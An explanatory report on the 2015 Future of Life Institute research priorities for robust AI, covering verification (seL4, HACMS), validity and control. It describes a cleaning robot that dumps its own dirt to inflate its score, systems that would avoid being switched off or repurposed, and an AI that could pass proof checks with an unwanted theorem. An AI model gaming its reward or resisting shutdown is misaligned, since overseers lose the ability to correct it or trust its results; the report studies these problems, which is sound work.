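# The 2015 Future of Life Institute research priorities for robust and beneficial AI: how verification, validity, security and control sorted the harms

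## The document, its authors and its four headings

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* is a research agenda that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the AI researcher Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark drafted in January 2015. It accompanied an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that began work in 2014 and aimed to steer powerful technologies away from very large risks. The letter was short and general, and the agenda supplied the detail. The agenda covers economics, law and computer science. Its computer science part sorts the ways an AI system can fail under four headings: verification, validity, security and control.

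Each heading names a field of research and rests on an assumption about where harm comes from. A flaw in a program suggests that the people who wrote it are to blame, while a break-in suggests that the intruder is. Some harms fit this division of blame much better than others, and the ones that fit badly matter most for judging the scheme.

### The San Juan conference and the open letter

The priorities document grew out of a meeting called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, described it as the institute's first conference, and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, credited it with producing the research priorities. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, funded the meeting. The organizers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission.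 According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organizing committee included three founders of the AI company DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Russell and Tegmark.

The program had four themes: the economic impact of AI, how and when human-level AI might arrive, the prospect of an "intelligence explosion" (rapid, sustained self-improvement by machines), and law and ethics. No session had software verification or computer security in its title. The Monday morning session on law came closest to the question of blame. Its organizers asked how to make sure that autonomous systems do what people want, and then "who should be held liable if things go wrong?" The priorities document separates these questions, placing the first under computer science, with the four headings, and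 liability in a different part of the agenda.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford, the letter followed shortly after the conference. The Future of Life Institute's letter is a few paragraphs long and has the same title as the attached document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which has caused some confusion. The signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Over 8,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern machine learning, as well as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

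The list of names shows that by early 2015 a large part of the field was willing to call this research important and timely. It is weak evidence that anyone agreed with a particular way of sorting failures, because the letter does not use the four headings and offers the attachment only as a source of examples. The clause about what "we" want covers only a system that departs from the wishes of the people in charge of it, so a system that does something harmful because those people want it still meets the standard.

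### Who wrote the document, and in which versions

Russell is a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Dewey was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute. A footnote to the January text credits Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah with "major input" and names seventeen other people who gave feedback. They included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson; the law professor Ryan Calo; Heather Roff, who had written on autonomous weapons; and Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the long-term risks of AI. Their backgrounds were as varied as the document's topics, which range from wages to machines that rewrite themselves.

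Four texts are in circulation, and they are easy to mix up. The earliest is the January attachment, last updated on January 23, 2015. A longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, repeats much of that text and adds lists of specific questions for potential applicants for the institute's grants. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) is the journal article, which *AI Magazine* published on December 31, 2015. A nearly identical preprint, posted in February 2016 under the same title (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), has short biographies and a newer count of signatures, over 8,000 instead of the magazine's "nearly 7000".

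The Future of Life Institute's grants program funded research in the areas that the priorities document summarizes, according to the institute's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial AI* (2016). Applicants could also propose relevant topics that the survey had missed.

The definitions of the four headings are the same in all four texts, apart from punctuation. Other passages changed between January and December, including the wording on autonomous weapons and the conclusion. In January the conclusion ended with the hope that AI would stay "aligned with human interests". By December some people had called the agenda "anti-AI". Russell and colleagues "vigorously" rejected the charge in the new conclusion and added that AI researchers have a duty to make sure the technology's impact is beneficial. This duty places responsibility on the people who build the systems, as the technical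 headings mostly do.

### Two agendas with different shapes

The priorities document contains a short-term agenda and a long-term agenda, which are structured differently. Readers who remember only the four headings tend to forget this.

The short-term agenda has three parts. The part on economics covers forecasts of which jobs machines will take over and which markets AI will disrupt, policies that could soften the effects, and whether measures such as GDP would still describe the economy accurately. The part on law and ethics covers liability for autonomous vehicles, the trade-offs these vehicles must make between injury and material cost, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the professional duties of computer scientists. It ends with policy questions, such as whether anyone could verify that a firm or government complies with a rule. Verification, validity, security and control appear only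 in the third part, on computer science.

The long-term agenda consists of those four headings and nothing else.

| Subject | Short-term agenda | Long-term agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Jobs, markets, policy, economic measures | No section |
| Law and ethics | Liability, machine ethics, weapons, privacy, professional ethics | No section |
| Verification | Proofs about software and about agents that learn | Proofs about systems that modify themselves |
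| Validity | False assumptions and mistaken requirements | Concepts and values that must hold up in new situations |
| Security | Exploitable bugs, intrusions, malware | The same, plus "containers" for the AI system itself |
| Control | A human in or on the loop, mainly in vehicles and weapons | Systems that accept correction or shutdown |

The empty cells affect how the document treats blame when an official who has every right to operate an AI system uses it to oppress people. The document places that conduct under law and ethics in the short term, but has no heading for it in the long term, when the authors expect systems to be far more powerful. The grants survey has further chapters on forecasting and on policy and collaboration, but these are separate from the long-term agenda and don't change its four headings.

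"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" carries its technical headings forward under the same names and in the same order, with new material for each. It does nothing comparable for law or economics. A charitable reader could carry the law and ethics part forward anyway, since the paper warns twice that its examples are not exhaustive and legal questions still apply when machines get smarter, but the new material under the technical headings weakens that reading.

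### Why work on the long term at all

In 2015 a section on machines that surpass human beings needed justification, and Russell and colleagues had a precedent. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, ran a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired it, and both later sat on the organizing committee for the San Juan conference. Russell and colleagues call their document a "natural continuation" of such efforts.

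"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also quotes the panel at some length. The panel's subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, and Control" reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", but still saw value in more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". Two of the four later headings, verification and control, already appear in this wording, as does the argument that one can doubt an intelligence explosion and still want the research.

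"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) notes that some AI researchers aim to build systems that learn from experience as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Estimates of the chance of success vary widely, but the paper argues that few researchers would say with great confidence that it is negligible, since confident dismissals have a poor record. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 the Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, dismissed interplanetary travel as "utter bilge". The paper concludes that a non-negligible chance of success is enough to justify a modest investment in research on robust AI, just as homeowners insure houses that will probably never burn down.

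The comparison works for what it sets out to show, which is that low odds alone don't settle the matter. It leaves a good deal out, though. Let *p* be the probability that researchers build such systems, *q* the probability that these systems then cause a disaster if nobody has done the safety research, *r* the share of that risk which the research would remove, and *L* the size of the loss. Spending an amount *c* on the research makes sense, on a simple reckoning of expected value, when

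*p* × *q* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

The anecdotes about Rutherford and Woolley bear only on *p*. They are also hand-picked, since nobody collects the confident dismissals that turned out to be correct. For a homeowner, *q* hardly matters because a fire is a loss by definition, whereas a successful AI project might do no harm. Insurance also pays out after the fire, but research is worth the money only if it lowers the risk beforehand. So *r* has to be above zero, which makes research more like a smoke alarm. The insurance comparison therefore depends on support for *q* and *r* from elsewhere in the long-term agenda, where "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" explains why a capable system might resist being switched off and judges that work on the problem "appears tractable and useful".

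### The four headings and their questions

The technical part opens with a quotation from Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, two computer scientists who wrote in 1994 that society "will reject autonomous agents" unless their makers have "some credible means of making them safe". Both men signed the open letter twenty-one years later. Their warning concerns public trust in machines that act on their own, and Russell and colleagues use it to explain the growing interest in systems that come with strong guarantees. They then list the ways in which an AI system "may fail to perform as desired", each matched to a field of research:

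- Verification is the problem of proving that a system "satisfies certain desired formal properties". ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity is the problem of ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviors or consequences. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security is the problem of preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties".
- Control is the problem of keeping meaningful human control over a system once it has begun to operate. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

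"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" presents a verification theorem as a conditional: if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, then the system's behavior satisfies the requirements ψ. Together φ and ψ make up the specification, the formal statement of what the system must do and under what circumstances. Verification means proving that the conditional holds for a given design. Validity fails when the proof is correct but the system still does damage, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong set of requirements.

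That formula does not cover security and control, which concern people who act on a system that already exists. Security deals with an intruder who wants to use the system for some other purpose, and control deals with a rightful operator who wants to correct it or turn it off.

The questions attached to verification and validity are much older than the document. They come from software engineering and are usually credited to Barry Boehm. A textbook passage in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits him with asking, in 1984, "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification. The 1984 article is *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (Boehm, 1984). He had published a conference paper on the same subject five years earlier, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software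 requirements and design specifications* (Boehm, 1979), so the questions may well be older than the textbook's date. Russell and colleagues use them without citing him.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also changed the tense of Boehm's questions. Boehm's engineer asks "am I building" during the work, when a bad requirement is still easy to fix. The engineer of 2015 asks "did I build" about a finished system. The question for control, which has no counterpart in Boehm's pair, is whether anybody can still fix that system once it has been built wrong.

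### Who caused the harm

The questions given for verification, validity and control are in the builder's voice. "Did I build the system right?", the question for verification, makes a failed proof or a bug the builder's failure. "Did I build the right system?", the question for validity, does the same for a badly chosen requirement. The question for control begins with the builder admitting a mistake. Security has no first-person question, and its definition refers instead to "unauthorized parties", people outside the project who mean to interfere with it.

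The grants survey's table of contents supplies the missing question for security, "How can I prevent unauthorized access?" This question is about guarding against someone else's wrongdoing, while the other three are about mistakes the person asking may have made. It is also narrower than the survey's definition of security, because an attacker may be able to manipulate a system without gaining access to its internals.

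Russell and colleagues were sorting research topics for computer scientists, so it was natural to put the mnemonic in the builder's voice, and they did not set out a theory of responsibility. But a list of research topics steers attention and money toward the causes it names, and this one had a grants program behind it. A funder who worked from the four headings alone would have paid for better proofs, requirements, defenses and off-switches. Work on restraining the rightful owner of a powerful system would have had to fall under law and ethics.

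The harms under the document's headings have two kinds of cause, which it does not give general names, so this report calls them builder error and external attack. Builder error is harm traceable to a mistake by the people who designed or built the system. External attack is harm traceable to an outsider who manipulates it. The two overlap, since an outsider often gets in through a builder's mistake, and Russell and colleagues closely link resistance to low-level attacks with "freedom from bugs".

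Blame could also fall on an authorized user who does harm with the system, or on the system itself. The short-term agenda treats the system only as something that works or fails. The long-term agenda is less clear-cut. Its security section adds the task of defending against attacks "from within a system as well as from external actors". Its control section describes a system that would "rationally avoid" being repurposed or deactivated, because either would stop it from finishing its task, and calls systems that do not behave this way corrigible. An attack from within is hard to describe without treating the system as the attacker, even though people built it and gave it its task.

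By 2019, writers usually classed harm from AI as accident or misuse, and some had added structural risk. The priorities document uses none of these terms as a heading, so applying them to it is hindsight. Accident risk is the risk of harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Structural risk arises when AI changes the incentives and environment in which people act, or when these shape how people build AI. It can cause harm even if nothing malfunctions and nobody misuses anything.

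Most of what the document has under verification, validity and control would count as accident risk. Much of its economics part would count as structural risk, because wages can collapse while every program runs exactly as its makers and owners intended. Deliberate harm by an authorized user, which fits under none of the four headings, would count as misuse. An outsider taking over a system, which falls under security, meets the definitions of both misuse and accident, because a person is using AI with malicious intent and the system is behaving in a way that neither its builder nor its owner intended.

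## Verification: the seL4 operating-system kernel

Russell and colleagues' first example under verification is seL4, an operating-system kernel that contains no AI. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. It controls which program runs next and which memory each program may use, so a fault in the kernel can undermine every other program on the machine, however well those programs are written.

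seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers kept this privileged part as small as they could. Device drivers, for example, run outside it as ordinary programs. That left 8,700 lines of code in the language C and 600 lines of assembler, few enough for a team to attempt a complete proof. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported what they believed to be the first formal proof that a whole general-purpose kernel behaves exactly as its specification requires.

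### How the proof works

The team described the kernel three times, in increasing detail. The abstract specification describes what each operation does but not how. For the scheduler, which chooses the next program thread to run, it requires only that the kernel pick any ready thread or an idle one. The executable specification adds the method, which is to search the queues in order of priority and let the threads within each queue take turns. The C code implements this with pointers and arrays.

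Klein and colleagues proved that each description "refines" the one above it, meaning that the more detailed version never does anything the more abstract version rules out. For each pair of descriptions, they showed that if both start in matching states, then for every step the detailed version takes, the abstract version permits a step that leaves the two in matching states again. The match therefore holds through any sequence of steps. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code does only what the abstract specification permits.

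In the priorities document's notation, the abstract specification is the requirement ψ, and φ is the team's assumptions, including those about the hardware. The model places no limits on what programs running on the kernel can do, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. If φ is true, the kernel cannot crash, enter an infinite loop or suffer a buffer overflow.

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Of the 20, 9 went into general tools and 11 into seL4 itself, five times the work of building the kernel. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to need only 6 person-years of proof, since the tools now existed.

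Student projects and a port to another type of processor had already exposed 16 defects in the kernel's C code, and verification found another 144. Most were simple mistakes. For instance, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code compared the result with zero. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Ordinary testing had missed them, which supports the case for formal proof.

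Changes to the kernel also take a lot of work to verify. One new system call took a day to design and write, and less than a week of one person's time to verify. But when the team altered how programs reply to each other, a change to less than 5% of the code, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. The proofs have grown as developers added features and proved further properties, and Andronick (2022) put them at more than a million lines in *The seL4 Verification Journey*. A learning system changes every time its developers retrain it, so a proof technique that requires this much work after revisions is poorly suited to it.

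### What the proof takes for granted

Klein and colleagues advertised "0 bugs" in their 2009 slides presenting the result, with an asterisk and the words "conditions apply". The conditions were the parts the team assumed worked correctly, namely the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware, and they proved everything else.

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof from the C code to the binary code that the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler on some types of processor. The seL4 Foundation, which now maintains the kernel, describes the remaining assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs still assume that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct on ARM processors, and that no device overwrites the kernel by writing directly to memory. The proof that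 secrets do not leak does not cover timing, from which an attacker can sometimes work out what another program is doing. The theorem also no longer applies if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

The record since 2009 suggests that these conditions are the actual limits of the guarantee. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defect in verified code in more than 15 years of tests and use. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about compiler and hardware. The foundation has an interest in reporting success, but it also reports faults, and they occurred where the theory predicts.

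According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, version 17.0.0 of the kernel, released in 2026, fixed problems in unverified configurations and in code outside the scope of the proofs. The AI company Anthropic had reported a number of them. An outside auditor therefore still had security-relevant work to do, even on a kernel verified as thoroughly as seL4.

### DARPA's flying tests

The other success story in the priorities document is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a program of the US military research agency DARPA. DARPA's *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems* defines high assurance as being "functionally correct and satisfying appropriate safety and security properties". In 2015 Russell and colleagues could cite only the program's aims. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards published the results in *The HACMS program* (2017).

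The researchers worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots. At the start, DARPA hired professional attackers and gave them six weeks with the vehicles and the source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in all the vehicles. They took over the quadcopter in mid-flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

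The defenders then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, using languages and tools that rule out certain classes of error. They proved, among other things, that the software would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The attackers had another six weeks with full access to the code and failed to break in.

The next test was harder and is more relevant to AI. The defenders used seL4 to split the quadcopter's mission computer into two parts. One held the verified code, including communication with the ground. The other ran Linux and unverified software that processed camera images, and the attackers received full administrator rights there. They attacked during a flight and destroyed the vision software, but they could not leave that part of the computer or disturb the flight. "We can actually use this technology in systems we care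 about", Kathleen Fisher, the program's founding manager, told Quanta Magazine (2016).

Fisher and colleagues were reporting on their own project, and six weeks without a break-in does not prove that the system is secure. The tests also excluded physical attacks and faulty hardware. Still, the result is impressive within those limits, because real attackers rarely start with the source code and administrator rights.

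The defenders verified the software around the camera program but not the program itself, although it was the closest thing on board to what the priorities document means by an AI system. Russell and colleagues had hoped that designers would build AI on verified foundations and also verify the AI itself, component by component. HACMS provided good evidence for the foundations. It also added a verified "geofence", a monitor that overrides the other software before the aircraft can leave a set area. Such a monitor works whatever the cause of the bad behavior, so it offers some protection against a component that nobody can verify, but it cannot ensure that the component makes good decisions.

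There is also a dispute about how far guarantees for components extend to the whole system. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, argued in her keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that each part may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable. seL4 is partial evidence for her argument, because its isolation guarantee holds only if whoever sets up the system does not give two supposedly separate programs access to each other's memory.

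### Unknown surroundings and systems that learn

Russell and colleagues give two reasons why AI is harder to verify than a kernel. One is that a kernel runs on a known machine, whose behavior the manufacturer has documented, while a robot or a car operates in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. An engineer can still try to prove that the system acts correctly given the information it has, for example that a car always brakes when its cameras detect a pedestrian. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't show that the cameras will detect every pedestrian.

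Because designers cannot write down everything in advance, they also let the system learn, and then the guarantees become statistical. The simplest kind shows why they cost so much. Suppose a learning program picks a rule from a finite set *H* of candidates, and picks one that got all *m* training examples right. Call a rule bad if it errs in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and *m* independent examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is no more than e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that any of them slips through is at most |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*). To keep this chance below some small number δ, the builder needs

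*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where |*H*| is the number of candidate rules, ε the error rate the builder will tolerate, δ the risk that the guarantee itself fails, and ln the natural logarithm. The table sets δ at 0.01 throughout. Its lower half is for a network with a million adjustable numbers of 16 bits each, which is tiny by current standards.

| Candidate rules, &#124;*H*&#124; | Tolerated error rate, ε | Independent examples needed |
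|---|---|---|
| 2^1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 70,000 |
| 2^1,000 | 1 in a million | about 700 million |
| 2^16,000,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1.1 billion |
| 2^16,000,000 | 1 in a million | about 11 trillion |

Raising the confidence in this formula takes few extra examples, and cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a billion adds only about 1,600 to the first row. Lowering the error rate takes many more, because *m* grows in direct proportion to 1/ε. An error rate of one in a million is not especially low for a machine that acts all the time, since a car that makes ten decisions a second makes a million in about 28 hours of driving.

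The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough. In practice, networks often do well with far fewer, but the builder then has only test results and no such guarantee. The formula also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same conditions the system will meet in use. These assumptions fail outside the laboratory, where successive frames from one camera, for example, are not independent. Russell and colleagues call settings that meet these assumptions "somewhat unrealistic" and add that the sample sizes are prohibitive even there.

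### Systems that rewrite themselves

The long-term agenda adds a difficulty that no amount of data would remove, involving systems that modify or replace themselves, perhaps many times. Russell and colleagues state the problem in one sentence and refer to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but the argument is easier to follow through a related theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

Imagine a system A that reasons in a formal theory *T*, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. Its designers let it take a step only after it has proved in *T* that the step is safe. A now considers handing over to an improved version, B, which follows the same rule and uses the same theory. A cannot check B's future steps one by one, because the point of B is to find steps that A would not have thought of. It needs a general argument:

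1. B takes a step only if *T* contains a proof that the step is safe.
2. If *T* contains a proof that a step is safe, then the step is safe.
3. Therefore every step B takes is safe.

Line 1 follows from B's design. The argument fails at line 2, which A has to prove within *T*. If □*S* means "*T* contains a proof of *S*", where *S* is the claim that a particular step is safe, then line 2 reads □*S* → *S*. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves □*S* → *S*, then *T* also proves *S*. So if A could establish line 2 for every step, *T* would prove every step safe, including the disastrous ones, and the safeguard would block nothing. If *T* could also prove that some step was dangerous, *T* would be inconsistent.

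Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which *S* is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. Then □*S* → *S* means that *T* is consistent, and no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

A could avoid this by reasoning in a stronger theory than B does, since a strong theory can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But then B would have to reason in a weaker theory than A, and B's successor in a weaker one still, even though each system is meant to improve on the last. Russell and colleagues leave open whether there is a better solution, and cite work on the problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

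The obstacle applies when the guarantee depends on the successor's own reasoning. People can still prove that a particular program meets a particular specification, as the seL4 team did each time it changed the kernel. People face a version of the obstacle too. The seL4 Foundation assumes that the logic behind its proofs is consistent, and adds that an inconsistency would be a bigger problem for mathematics than the correctness of one kernel. Engineers accept that assumption for reasons outside the proof, which a machine that may act only on proof cannot do. The argument also doesn't apply directly to systems whose developers rely on training and testing, because those systems don't prove their actions safe.

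### Where verification stood in 2026

Verification of conventional software has progressed steadily but slowly. According to seL4 Foundation slides from 2024, 18 of the kernel's 32 configurations (56%) had proofs. The foundation announced that the company Proofcraft completed the security proofs for 64-bit ARM processors in 2026, seventeen years after the original result for this program of about 10,000 lines.

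Many neural networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so each unit is in one of two states. Even a very small network, with 300 such units, can have up to 2^300 combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90. Verification tools avoid checking each combination by calculating limits that cover many at once, but they still work only on networks far smaller than the language models of 2026.

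The properties they can prove are also modest. A typical one is that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel of a given picture changes by more than a small amount. This is a proper theorem with a φ and a ψ, but it covers only one picture at a time, and the unchanging answer may be wrong. People care about whether the network recognizes pedestrians, but nobody has a formal definition of "pedestrian" to put into ψ, and larger computers will not solve that.

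Machine-written proofs could reduce the labor of verification more. A proof checker is a small program that tests every step of a proof and rejects a bad one, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Having AI write the proofs could cut the work below the 11 person-years that seL4's proof required. It could also ease the shortage of experts, of whom there were fewer than 5,000 in the world by a 2006 estimate that Fisher and colleagues cite. Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 claimed in his keynote abstract for the seL4 Foundation's 2026 conference that AI was "rapidly lowering the barrier to entry" for formal methods. The claim is plausible, but he gave no figures there, and his company sells systems that rely on formal methods.

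The grants survey warns that formal verification might be best in the long run but still too expensive for the teams closest to building superintelligence when they need it. Cheaper proofs would help with that, but not with deciding what to prove. An AI system that wrote both the specification and the proof could pass the check by proving a theorem that nobody wanted.

### Whose mistake a bug is

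A verification failure is an error by the builders alone. The program does not do what they set out to make it do, although the requirement was right, the surroundings were as expected, no outsider interfered, and the user did nothing wrong. The programmer who compared 0xFF with zero made this kind of error.

The grants survey lists bugs that its contributors considered especially hazardous, and not all of them are clearly the builder's fault. Some go unnoticed in testing and appear only at scale, such as a counter that exceeds the largest number the machine can store. That is still the builder's error, and a preventable one. The survey proposes that programming languages should stop with an error message when it happens. The builder also causes "Heisenbugs", which vanish when someone runs the program in a debugging tool, and bugs that depend on the exact timing of parallel tasks. The builder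 is less clearly at fault for these, because a careful person could test for months and never see them. The seL4 team avoided much of this trouble by verifying the kernel for a single processor only. Developers later found defects in the unverified multi-processor version, according to the seL4 Foundation.

Portability bugs fit the verification category worst. They arise when a program moves to a different software library or chip, such as another maker's graphics processor. The program may be correct for the machine it was written for, and the new chip may work as its manual describes. The mistake then lies in an assumption that neither builder checked. "The builder" in the document's question is often several companies that have never spoken to each other. In the document's terms, φ is false, which makes this a failure of validity even though the survey lists it under verification.

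With a learning system, a builder who collects all 70,000 examples in the table still accepts a 1% risk that the guarantee fails, and errors in 1% of cases even if it holds. When one of those errors injures somebody, the code may have no faults and the guarantee may have held. The builder's responsibility then rests on the decision to accept those odds and use the system, which a proof cannot settle.

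Fisher and colleagues note that society has traditionally not held software authors responsible for flaws in their code. They suggest that verification might become a very good investment if companies in some industries had to pay for the damage such flaws cause.

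## Validity: the vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt

A verified system can still do harm if the assumptions φ are false or the requirements ψ are wrong. Russell and colleagues add a third case, in which the system meets a sensible ψ but people find its behavior "highly undesirable in practice" only because φ is false.

A robot vacuum cleaner can go wrong in all of these ways. Suppose its maker proves that it leaves the whole floor clean (ψ), assuming that a clean square stays clean (φ). If a child then walks in with muddy shoes, φ is false and the floor ends up dirty, which violates ψ. Now suppose ψ requires the robot to pick up every small loose object, and φ is the assumption that dirt is the only such object on the floor. If an earring falls off a table, the robot satisfies ψ by picking it up, and the owner loses the earring only because φ was false. The priorities document uses a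 vacuum cleaner to illustrate the remaining possibility, a requirement that is wrong in itself.

### Where the example comes from

Russell had published a version of this example twenty years earlier. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) suggested judging a cleaning robot by how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warned in a footnote that "some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning", clean it up quickly and get a good score. They added that people really want to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder than weighing the dirt.

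A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* moved the warning into the main text and changed the example, so that the robot now empties its own container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The priorities document repeats this version.

### The score and the floor

Suppose the floor holds 10 units of dirt and the robot scores one point for each unit it collects. Cleaning the floor once earns 10 points. If the robot then dumps the dirt and collects it five more times, it has 60 points and a clean floor. If it dumps the dirt once more and stops, the floor is as dirty as it was at the start and the score is still 60.

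A line of bookkeeping shows what went wrong. Let *C* be the dirt collected, *D* the dirt on the floor at the start, *R* the dirt remaining, and *U* all the dirt that anyone, including the robot, has put on the floor since. Then

*C* = *D* − *R* + *U*.

After one cleaning, the score is 10 − 0 + 0 = 10. After five dumps and five more cleanings it is 10 − 0 + 50 = 60, and after the final dump it is 10 − 10 + 60 = 60. As long as *U* stays at zero, collecting the most dirt is the same as leaving the least behind, so the designer has no reason to notice that the requirement covers only collection. Once the robot can raise *U*, it can raise its score without limit, whether or not the floor ends up clean.

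Russell and colleagues present this as a mistake in ψ, but an engineer could just as well call it a false φ, since the requirement would have been harmless if nothing ever put dirt back on the floor. Locking the dirt container would make the assumption true, at least until the robot found another source of dirt, as the one in the 1995 footnote did. Rewriting the requirement addresses both sources of dirt. Under either diagnosis, the designer is to blame for overlooking *U*.

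### Why rewarding a clean floor works

*Intelligent Agents* instead proposes awarding one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. Suppose the ten units of dirt lie on ten squares, the robot cleans one square per step, and dumping the dirt takes one step and dirties all ten squares again. The table compares the two scores over 100 steps.

| What the robot does | Points for dirt collected | Points for clean squares | Floor at the end |
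|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans once and stops | 10 | 955 | Clean |
| Cleans, then dumps and recollects five times | 60 | 680 | Clean |
| Does the same, then dumps once more | 60 | 330 | Dirty |

The robot that cleans once earns 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 points while it works, and then 10 points for each of the remaining 90 steps. A robot that dumps its dirt and cleans again loses 55 points each time, 10 during the dump and 45 while it catches up. It loses another 350 after the final dump, because the floor stays dirty for the last 35 steps. Collecting the dirt again cannot make up the loss, because a clean floor already earns the maximum of 10 points per step.

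This is the basis for the textbook's general rule that designers should base the score on what they want in the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave. Collecting dirt is a behavior, which the designer picked because it usually leads to a clean floor.

Even the better score can be the same for different behaviors. A robot that keeps five squares clean for all 100 steps earns 500 points, and so does one that keeps all ten clean for half the time and none for the other half. The textbook compares this to the choice between an economy where everyone lives in moderate poverty and one where some are rich and others very poor. A designer who cares about the difference has to specify it in ψ.

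### Why nobody can prove the specification right

Specification errors are common in ordinary software too, and Russell and colleagues note that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. They also hold that nobody can verify the specification itself. A proof that ψ leads to good results needs a formal definition of "good results", which nobody has written.

Somebody could try to write such a definition, *G*. A mathematician might then prove that any system satisfying ψ also satisfies *G*, much as the seL4 team proved that their C code satisfied a more abstract description. But people would still have to judge whether *G* matches what they want, which is the original question again. Adding more layers wouldn't remove the need for human judgment, because people would still have to judge the top one.

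Checking can still be useful. The vacuum cleaner's designer could have tried to prove that a robot with the highest possible score always leaves a clean floor. The proof would have failed, with the final dump as a counterexample. Such checks catch the bad results that someone thought to check for.

Deciding what counts as good behavior is partly an ethical question, and Russell and colleagues want ethicists and engineers to work on it together. They cite Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's argument that it matters how much computation a moral theory requires. A self-driving car has a fraction of a second to choose, so if a theory takes longer than that to apply, the car's designers need a faster approximation. This raises the vacuum cleaner problem again, because the approximation is one more ψ that stands in for what people care about.

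*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* attributes a more pessimistic view to long-term safety researchers. On this view, seemingly any explicit moral code is incomplete and will produce perverse results, particularly in conditions its writers did not have in mind. The survey suggests combining several codes that partly disagree, in the hope that the combination would be more robust than any one of them. This could help where the codes have different gaps, but not where they all share the same one.

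### Values too broad to write down

The vacuum cleaner's owner cares about one property of the floor, its cleanliness. The long-term agenda deals with systems that act powerfully across many areas of life, where failures of validity could do far more harm. Russell and colleagues argue that it may not be practical to write out people's preferences for such systems at all. Their example is a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, covering an entire body of law. Even a literal translation of the law into such a formula was far beyond anyone's abilities in 2015.

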